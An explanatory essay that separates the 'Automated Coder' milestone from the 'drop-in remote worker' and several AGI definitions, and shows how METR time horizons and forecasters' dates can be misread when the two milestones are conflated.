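# AI That Can Code and AI That Can Replace a Remote Worker

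## What a coding system does and what a remote worker does

AI companies have sold systems that write software since the early 2020s, and much of the forecasting about advanced AI now focuses on two milestones. One is a system that can take over the coding work at a company. The other is a system that can take over the whole job of a remote worker, meaning anyone who works through a computer and could do so from home, such as an accountant, translator, recruiter or insurance claims handler. The milestones overlap because many software engineers are remote workers, and people often write as if reaching one meant reaching the other.

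Whether that is right depends a good deal on what each milestone requires, and the definitions in use vary more than the shared vocabulary suggests. The distinction between a task and a job helps to separate the two milestones. A task is a bounded piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as fixing a known bug in a program. A job is a continuing responsibility that involves many tasks and includes choosing which ones to do.

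### From coding assistant to Automated Coder

A coding assistant writes or edits code at a person's request. The person decides what to build, runs the result and judges it. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, plans, writes code, runs it, reads the errors and corrects them over many steps with little supervision. The line is blurry in practice because the same product can work either way. A simple test is whether a person has to notice when the program crashes and make a new request.

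The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, defines the next step up, the Automated Coder, much more exactly. The test compares two hypothetical versions of the same AI company. One has no human coders and runs the AI on up to 5% of its computing power. The other keeps its human coders but doesn't use AI for coding. The AI is an Automated Coder if the first company moves as fast as the second. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the test more plainly as whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

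Real companies use people and AI together, but neither imagined company does. A company's AI could pass this test and the company could still lose a lot by sending its engineers home, because engineers and AI together might do better than either alone. The group also describes an Automated Coder as replacing the project's entire coding staff, which sounds like a stricter requirement than the test that defines it. The earlier "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027* had to meet a higher bar. It had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one and worked 30 times faster, with 30 copies of each.

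An Automated Coder also does not replace the company's researchers, who still have to pick research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste. The project's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, adds research taste equal to that of the company's top researcher. The milestones so far cover only work inside an AI company, not other jobs such as accounting.

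### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the phrase "drop-in remote worker" to the debate in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. The chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* compares GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a clever new hire five minutes into the first day, who has read no company documents, met no colleagues and knows nothing about the firm's code.

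Aschenbrenner thought a few additions would turn such a chatbot into a colleague. One was onboarding, perhaps by giving the model a great deal of company material to read. Another was the ability to stay coherent through long tasks. He estimated that people think at about 100 tokens (fragments of words) a minute, so the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equalled a few minutes of thought, while several months of work would take millions. The model would also have to use a computer as a person does, with video calls, email, shared documents and ordinary software. Such a system would join a company, message its colleagues on Slack, make pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and work alone for weeks to finish a large project. He expected companies to adopt it abruptly because it would need little integration work.

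The remote worker in this picture is a software engineer, as the pull requests show. Aschenbrenner also describes artificial general intelligence in two ways within a few paragraphs. The first is AI that can automate basically all cognitive jobs, by which he means all jobs that people could do remotely. The second is a system that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs, which is the work of an AI researcher or engineer. An AI that does the work of AI engineers could still be very bad at handling insurance claims. Aschenbrenner put the two together because he believed that automated AI research would quickly lead to the automation of everything else, but that is a prediction about the two milestones, not part of either definition.

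In the general definition, a drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can do a remote employee's job when the employer gives it the access, context and oversight that a human would get. Later definitions fill in the missing details in different ways.

One definition used by writers on AI safety compares the system with a human contractor. People may give the system a lot of help with setup, but it must then work on its own, with about as much oversight and context as a contractor would have. It must also be able to automate a set share of remote workers, either half or perhaps only a tenth, because automating a tenth would already change a lot. Any such share needs a reference date, because the jobs on offer change as AI improves. If people who once hired freelancers on a site such as Upwork now try a chatbot first, the jobs a chatbot can do stop appearing on the site, and the remaining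 jobs are the ones AI cannot yet do. A steadily improving system measured against each new year's vacancies could therefore stay just short of the milestone for a very long time.

The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by fixing the date. Its most demanding job-related milestone short of superintelligence is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make that testable, the project imagines dropping the system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. This test leaves less room for dispute than the other versions, but it doesn't quite match the milestone's name. Most remote jobs need a competent employee, not a world-class one, so a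 system could probably do 95% of them before it beat the best experts in every field.

Traders have faced the same ambiguities because a bet needs a rule for settling it. A question on the prediction market Manifold uses Aschenbrenner's concept as its standard for human-level AI. A system that is slower and more expensive than a human hire does not count, but one that is slower and much cheaper might, if it commonly makes sense to use it instead of hiring someone. The rule doesn't specify which remote workers should count. In the comments, the question's creator worries that AI might first meet the test for the cheapest and least skilled workers, and he suggests the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country as a better benchmark. Another commenter posted criteria written by the AI model Claude 3.7, including a 90% success rate on assigned tasks with no more supervision than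 an average human in the same role.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026), a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a test closer to a job trial. A judge designs a work experience of several days, which the candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, carries out through a computer with a web browser and Zoom. Unlike an ordinary test, it includes a training period, so the system has to learn a role after the trial begins.

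### Two working weeks

To see what these definitions cover, suppose an engineer and an accountant both work from home for the same AI company.

On Monday the engineer writes a tool for loading data and reviews two colleagues' code. On Tuesday a researcher asks her to make the evaluations faster, and she spends the morning finding out that only one is slow. She also has meetings. A training run crashes on Wednesday night while she is on call. On Friday she argues that the team should abandon her own tool and use an existing one.

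The accountant matches payments to invoices with a short script he wrote. He chases a manager for a missing receipt, decides how to book a contract that is half lease and half service, closes the month's accounts and answers the auditors' questions about the last quarter.

In the table, "yes" means the definition requires the system to do that part of the week's work. Products can often do more than the definition requires.

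| Part of the week | Coding assistant | Coding agent | Automated Coder | Drop-in remote worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Engineer** | | | | |
| Writing an agreed tool | Drafts on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewing colleagues' code | Comments on request | On request | Yes | Yes |
| Working out what a vague request means | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meetings and messages | No | No | Partly | Yes |
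| Repairing a crash at night | No | Once someone assigns it | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing what to build | No | No | Mostly no | Yes, as far as the engineer did |
| **Accountant** | | | | |
| Writing the matching script | Drafts on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chasing a missing receipt | No | No | No | Yes |
| Booking an unusual contract | No | No | No | Yes |
| Closing the month's accounts | No | No | No | Yes |
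| Answering the auditors | No | No | No | Yes |

The two milestones differ in how broad the work is, whether the AI must do a task or a whole job, how much supervision and context people supply, and how much the AI costs compared with a human.

The lower half of the table shows the difference in breadth. A perfect Automated Coder would take over the accountant's script but not the rest of his week's work. The skills that make a system good at code might also make it good at closing accounts, but that doesn't follow from the definition and would have to be tested on actual systems.

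The difference between tasks and jobs shows up mostly in the engineer's half, on Tuesday and Friday. The blogger ezyang gives an example in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*. If you asked a coding agent for a simple calculator program, you would be annoyed to get an automated test suite, crash reports and usage tracking as well. But if you made the same request and meant to release the program to the public, leaving out the test suite would be negligent. An assistant's first duty is to do what the user typed, while a senior engineer considers how the software will be used and works out what it needs, whether or not anyone mentioned it.

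Getting that judgment right takes context, and people currently supply most of it. ezyang points out that an experienced engineer who joins a large company to lead a new project starts by reading code and documents, talking to people, following colleagues who are on call and taking small starter tasks. To give an AI the same knowledge, someone could write all of it into the prompt for every project, or tell the model how to find it, which may involve questioning colleagues. A model with continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience, could instead pick it up on the job as people do. This last route may be slow for machines too, because they would have to wait for a feature to go live to learn what happens when it does. ezyang adds that even a model able to act as a senior engineer may not get the chance, since users do not expect their coding tool to ask them about the organisation's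 priorities for the half-year.

This is also why the Automated Coder column contains the word "partly". The test measures the speed of the whole company, which still has its researchers and managers. If they can write clearer requests and attend the meetings without losing much time, the AI doesn't have to do either. If they can't, the AI has to do this work, or the company slows down and the system fails the test. So an Automated Coder might do nearly everything the engineer did, or it might rely heavily on the people who remain. A drop-in remote worker gets only a login, some onboarding and a manager with other work to do, as a human replacement for the engineer would.

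An AI could qualify as an Automated Coder even if it cost more than the engineers' salaries, because the only limit on its cost is the 5% of the company's computing power. Definitions of the remote worker tend to be stricter about cost, because an employer has to prefer the AI to a hire. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists automated coding and most remote work as separate milestones, and sets a price limit only for remote work, which the AI must do for no more than a skilled human would cost. TED-AI is an exception, because it must be able to do any 10% of remote jobs but can use half of the AI computing power in the United States to do them.

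### Where the definitions of AGI fall

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known term in the field, but it is a poor guide to the difference between these milestones. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already coined it. The term now has several competing definitions, which do not correspond neatly to coding and remote work.

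OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that for almost any job you would rather hire the AI than a person. On that reading, AGI is at least as demanding a standard as the drop-in remote worker, because the definition isn't limited to work on a computer and requires the system to outperform people, while a drop-in worker only has to do the job. The definition is loose enough that informed people can disagree about whether a given model meets it. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* that it did not, noting among other examples that the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. Her argument reflects the difference between a task and a job, since she thought AI agents already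 surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects, partly because they did not learn as they worked.

Google DeepMind's scheme is a grid. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate a system on its performance and, separately, on its generality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
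- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A system can reach any of these levels as a narrow AI or as a general one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, as a narrow Virtuoso. The scheme's original table, as reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, put simple coding under narrow competence. An Automated Coder could therefore reach a high level as a narrow AI without counting as AGI. "Competent AGI", which takes the median skilled adult as its standard across most cognitive tasks, is the closest match to a drop-in remote worker.

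DeepMind's scheme judges a system's potential and ignores its deployment, so a capability counts even if no employer could get the model to use it. VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI according to DeepMind* quotes the researchers on how a system might be Expert in theory but only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. For someone deciding whether to hire, the practical level is what matters.

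Legg now uses a scale with two kinds of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. To check a system, Legg proposes testing it on a broad range of typical human tasks, then giving teams of people full access and months to look for weak points. Full AGI requires much more than the ability to replace a remote worker. Taken literally, minimal AGI could fall short of both milestones, because most people can neither write software nor close a company's accounts, although it is hard to imagine a system based on today's models that lagged in coding.

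*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed definition and the one furthest from the labour market. It requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that underlies many human intelligence tests, and give each a weight of 10%. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, but not coding or any profession. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they measure cognitive abilities rather than specialised economic know-how, and that the score does not directly predict automation. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.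 In an office, colleagues would probably have to explain the same things to it every day.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer two other terms for questions about work. "Recursive AI" can run the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input. It goes beyond an Automated Coder because it also decides what to research. "Replacement AI" goes beyond a remote worker because it does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project uses TED-AI when it plots dates for AGI. A forecast of "AGI" may therefore be about performance on a battery of psychological tests, in most of the economy or in 95% of American remote jobs.

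### Time horizon

Forecasters also want a measure that changes before any milestone is reached. They rely most on the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model takes.

Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, so its 50% time horizon is four hours. Its odds of success at that length are 1 to 1. Longer tasks are harder, so suppose the odds halve each time the task length doubles.

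| Task length for a skilled person | Odds of success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The same model therefore has an 80% time horizon of one hour. Both figures are correct, but an employer who has to find and fix every failure will care more about the 80% figure, and would probably want a 99% figure too.

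Real results are messier, so METR fits an S-shaped curve through them to find the task length at which the success rate crosses 50% or 80%. Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *AI Futures Model* that a model that gets better at some of the tasks can get a shorter horizon. Extra successes on short tasks can make the fitted curve steeper, and a steeper curve may cross 50% or 80% at a shorter task length. He also believes that the people who set the human times were more skilled on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which makes points along the scale harder to compare. He doubts that either flaw makes a huge difference.

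The number's meaning for work is less clear. According to the AI Futures Project, the most natural reading is that you are better off using the model for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hiring a human for much longer ones. This reading covers only coding, because the AI Futures Project treats METR's suite as a measure of coding. A model with a horizon of one working week would finish half of the week-long coding tasks it was given. The engineer's week was not such a task, because the engineer spent much of it finding out what the tasks were, and the scale does not cover the accountant's week at all. Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough even for the Automated Coder, which is only about coding. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% would be enough, or whether it would take a hundred years.

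## How forecasts come to treat one milestone as the other

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

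The 69-year gap is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were only about what was feasible. Grace and colleagues did not know the cause but suspected the framing of the questions. People who got the occupation question had first given dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and may have found it harder to believe that a machine could be a surgeon than that it could do "every task".

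The result shows how much forecast dates can change when a question asks about jobs instead of tasks, even among people who know the technology well, though neither question was specifically about coding or remote work. Forecasters also switch from tasks to jobs when they go from coding to remote work, but they usually haven't been asked about the two separately, which would reveal the difference.

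### One word, several dates

The easiest way to mix up the two milestones is to call them both AGI. People cite two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus as its date for AGI. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weakly general system has to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of a college entrance exam and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The general one has to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot to assemble a model car. Remote workers don't need to be able to play the video game or build the model car, and neither question requires the system to do anyone's job.

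In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It defined AGI much more demandingly, as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that they would, the median expert gave a median date of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

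So forecasts of "AGI" can give 2028, 2032 or 2050 without anyone having changed their mind. The definition can't account for the whole difference, because the institute also asked different people. But the word "every" must explain much of it, because a system that had overtaken the best accountants, translators and engineers would still not meet the definition if it were a mediocre recruiter.

Company forecasts have the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses "AGI" in its title for what Anthropic calls "powerful AI". For the details of the prediction, it has to go back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The system Amodei describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can also take on work that lasts days or weeks and do it as a capable employee would, asking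 questions where necessary. This describes a drop-in remote worker, and a very good coding agent would fall far short of it. The post calls the prediction unlikely to come true and says it would have been better if Anthropic had made it more precise.

Even people who warn about the problem can use one word for two milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi tells readers that forecasters are talking about different things and that careful ones will be precise. He then distinguishes the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until it has some physical effect on the world, and the time until humans can no longer change the outcome. Earlier in the same post, though, he uses "superintelligence" both for a system that can fully automate AI research and for one that can do all digital work.

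### What the AI Futures Project has forecast

The AI Futures Project forecasts each milestone separately, which shows how much a single forecaster's date depends on the definition. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's median was early 2032 for the Automated Coder and the start of 2035 for TED-AI. Reporting his coding date as his AGI date would therefore put AGI about three years too early. When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, his forecasts were only one year apart, with the superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI in 2031.

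The dates have since moved a lot. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder came forward to mid-2030 and Daniel Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their medians for TED-AI came forward by about a year and a half. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

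| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A median attached to the wrong milestone is wrong, even though the three-year difference between milestones looks small beside Lifland's 43-year range. A reader who sees only the median doesn't know how wide the range is.

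In November, the forecasters all moved their dates earlier. Four researchers from METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. All these figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

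The evidence behind the jump is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report as proprietary. The magazine also found that most people in the AI safety community still thought extreme risks were more likely to be years away than months. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

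The November update also brought the forecast dates for the two milestones closer together. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and TED-AI has about an even chance of arriving by the end of that year, a journalist who confuses them will be off by only a few months. The definitions are as different as before, but the forecasters expect AI to get from one to the other very quickly. If progress is slower than they expect, the journalist's error could again be years.

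The table below collects the main dates. The rows differ in who made the forecast and when, as well as in the milestone.

| Milestone | Forecaster | When made | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 |
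| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | November 2026 | 2027 |
| TED-AI | Lifland | January 2026 | Start of 2035 |
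| TED-AI | AI Futures Project's forecasters | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### The January 2026 corrections

Around the start of 2026, the Guardian and several other newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its forecast. The AI Futures Project replied in January that the reports contained substantial errors. Some implied that the team had once been confident a milestone would arrive in 2027, and some compared the year in the old scenario with a median from the new forecasts, which is a different kind of number.

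The scenario's year was roughly a mode, the single most likely date. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives AI an even chance of arriving, and it usually falls later because AI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today. One of the scenario's authors wrote in a discussion headed *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that the scenario had been faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028.

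Lifland's median forecast moved about two years later, from 2030 for the superhuman coder when the scenario came out to early 2032 for the Automated Coder in January 2026. Comparing the later median with the scenario's 2027 would mistakenly suggest that he had added five years. The two-year figure isn't exact either, because the superhuman coder was a somewhat harder milestone than the Automated Coder.

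A headline writer who refers to "the AI 2027 date" can confuse the forecast's mode with its median, or automated coding with the superintelligence that comes later in the scenario, or both. Either mistake can make an ordinary revision look like a retreat.

### Why software stands in for everything

Even a forecaster who distinguishes the two terms needs data, and the best data are about software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. Because the series covers six years on one scale, forecasters are strongly tempted to extrapolate it.

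METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that every task behind those figures involved software engineering or research. METR has since looked at other domains, but much of that data is less robust. Someone who wants to know when AI will handle insurance claims will find a good graph for programming and a worse one, or none, for insurance, so it is natural for them to use the programming graph.

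In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used the horizon to update his AGI timeline in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He noted that the horizon had taken about 135 days to double that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much. He specified that he meant agentic software engineering, but the title doesn't include that qualification, and people repeat titles more often than qualifications.

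The commentator Hanania quotes a less careful argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. A critic points to rapid growth on METR's measure, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Extrapolating them, the critic writes, "suggests very short timelines". The critic doesn't say which milestone the timelines are for. METR's measure and RE-Bench are about as relevant to an Automated Coder as any benchmark could be, but they don't cover much outside software and research, so they are less relevant to a system that could take over an accountant's job. The Epoch index covers more, but it doesn't test whether a system can do a job either.

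METR updated its time horizon work in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one new task, AI models designed evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, the horizon on tasks that a program can check continued to grow exponentially.

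These open-ended tasks still come from AI research, so they provide little evidence about insurance either. But they show that a forecaster who looks only at the time horizon can miss a large weakness, even close to the domain where METR measures that horizon.

### A week-long task and a week of work

The time horizon's units also cause confusion, because people measure employment in hours, weeks and months too. After METR's November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported The Information's finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The finding is about single tasks, but the headline sounds like a claim about everything an employee does in a week.

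Anyone who takes a headline about AI time horizons literally will expect far too much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of a professional who already knows the project. The tasks are also mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are much tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score.

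A time horizon also differs from a working week because of how METR defines a task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Only work whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault, counts as a long task.

This could make the time horizon look too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The accountant probably has very few tasks in a month that take more than a day or two and can't be split up, so an AI wouldn't need a one-month horizon to do most of the work. It would need to know the company's suppliers, notice the missing receipt and get an answer from the manager, and a longer horizon on software tasks would not show that it could do any of that.

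### A worked extrapolation

Suppose you want to know when AI will be able to do a month's work. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, based on a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 requires roughly a tenfold increase, or about 3.4 doublings.

The date now depends on the doubling time, and estimates of it differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives about seven months for the period since 2019. METR found roughly four months for more recent models. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of tasks and got 89 days using data since 2024. Faisal cites The Information for a figure of 3.6 months in November 2026.

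| Doubling time | Time for 3.4 doublings | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | About 10 months | March 2027 |
| 3.6 months | About 12 months | May 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | Mid-2027 |
| 7 months | About 24 months | Spring 2028 |

If the trend continues, some time between early 2027 and spring 2028 a model should be able to complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month. This assumes that the tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and that the person is new to the project. Such a model would be impressive, but it would still fail half of the time, and the calculation does not show whether it could hold a job for a month.

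On Kokotajlo's estimate, an AI with a 50% horizon of one month would fall well short of even an Automated Coder. In April 2026 he guessed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, down from his previous guess of three years.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours with its May task suite are unreliable. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and when a model can do most of the longest ones, few failures are left to show where its limit is. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, the forecast needs one doubling fewer, which brings the date forward by only three to seven months. But a longer extrapolation relies more on the assumption that 100-hour tasks behave like 10-hour tasks, which the May suite could not test.

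A bigger problem is that "software tasks" is a broad category. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's suite. For a model with a 16-hour horizon on the suite, that would mean about 320 hours, or nearly two working months. On such tasks, AI may have passed the one-month mark before the extrapolation begins.

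The horizon is shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's suite, by a factor of two or three according to Redwood. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. So the 50% horizon on these tasks was probably a bit below three hours. Starting from three hours in October 2026, a one-month horizon is 5.8 doublings away, which at four months each gives September 2028. The same arithmetic puts a one-month horizon in the past for easily checked software tasks but about two years away for OpenAI's daily research work.

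The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is larger still if the AI has to be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The adjustment involves some guesswork, but it favours the AI, so it can't explain why the OpenAI gap is so large. Naam also points out that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. He thinks the important question is whether success on real work is doubling as fast as success on benchmarks, and he finds that at OpenAI it grew much more slowly between June and October.

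### Nine lines of code in ten

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to decide what the software was for and how to design it, and he expected AI to make them more productive as long as they had such work. He thought AI would eventually take over those parts of the job too, but he didn't give that the same deadline. The 90% forecast was about writing code, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction that nine in ten programmers would lose their jobs.

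The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how many programmers a company needs. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week. It then gets a coding agent, which writes another 9,000 lines a week for tests, internal tools and experiments that nobody had time for before. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team still writes its 1,000 lines and also has to check the agent's 9,000.

If the amount of code stays the same, the agent might instead take over 900 of the 1,000 lines. An engineer who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code would then save 9 hours, assuming each line takes about the same time. That is less than a quarter of her week, and she will spend some of that time reading what the agent wrote. Her employer might still employ fewer engineers, or it might ask for more software, and the 90% figure is consistent with both.

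In their November update, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate a more informative number, the share of Anthropic's research and development tasks at each of several levels of automation. It covers more than writing code, and extrapolating it alone points to a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. But it is still a share of tasks, and a company that automated most of its tasks could need nearly all of its employees for the rest, or hardly any.

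### When the step is an argument

Some forecasters explicitly predict that automated coding will lead to the automation of all other remote work, so they aren't confusing the two milestones. *AI 2027* is the clearest case. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) says the scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. It estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same process would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, before any adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff. Such a forecast specifies when the process starts, when it ends and what happens in between, and could be wrong about any of these.

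Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its Anthropic report, makes the step just as openly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she first argues that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. She then writes that *if* the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. You can accept her reading of the report and still doubt that the acceleration will compound, for instance because you think experiments will run short of computing power.

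Short versions of the causal argument also leave out a step. When Zvi writes that TED-AI should follow quickly, he starts from a system that has taken over all of AI research. An Automated Coder still relies on people to choose the experiments, so the full argument has to go from coding to research and then from research to everything else. A forecaster might be confident about the first step and very unsure about the second.

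Lifland's forecasts are an example of arguing about the length of a step. In January 2026, his date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the AI Futures Model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, and he thought both would speed up progress. Someone who disagrees can reply that chip factories take years to build, which is also an argument about how long the step takes.

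It is useful to ask forecasters whether they would give each milestone a different date and what they expect to happen in between. Kokotajlo and Lifland have answers to both questions. The critic who wrote of "very short timelines" may have them too, but the sentence Hanania quotes doesn't include them. If an Automated Coder arrived in 2027 but no AI could handle an insurance claim from start to finish by 2032, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have to admit that their account of how one milestone leads to the other was wrong somewhere. A forecaster who had predicted only "AGI by 2027" could still claim to have been right.

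## The view that automated coding will soon bring the rest

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate the rest of remote work soon after coding. They think an Automated Coder would speed up AI research, and that faster research would produce AI able to do the other jobs. A simpler reason to treat coding as a leading indicator is that code can control nearly anything on a computer, so a good coding agent might already be a general computer worker that only needs the right tools and instructions.

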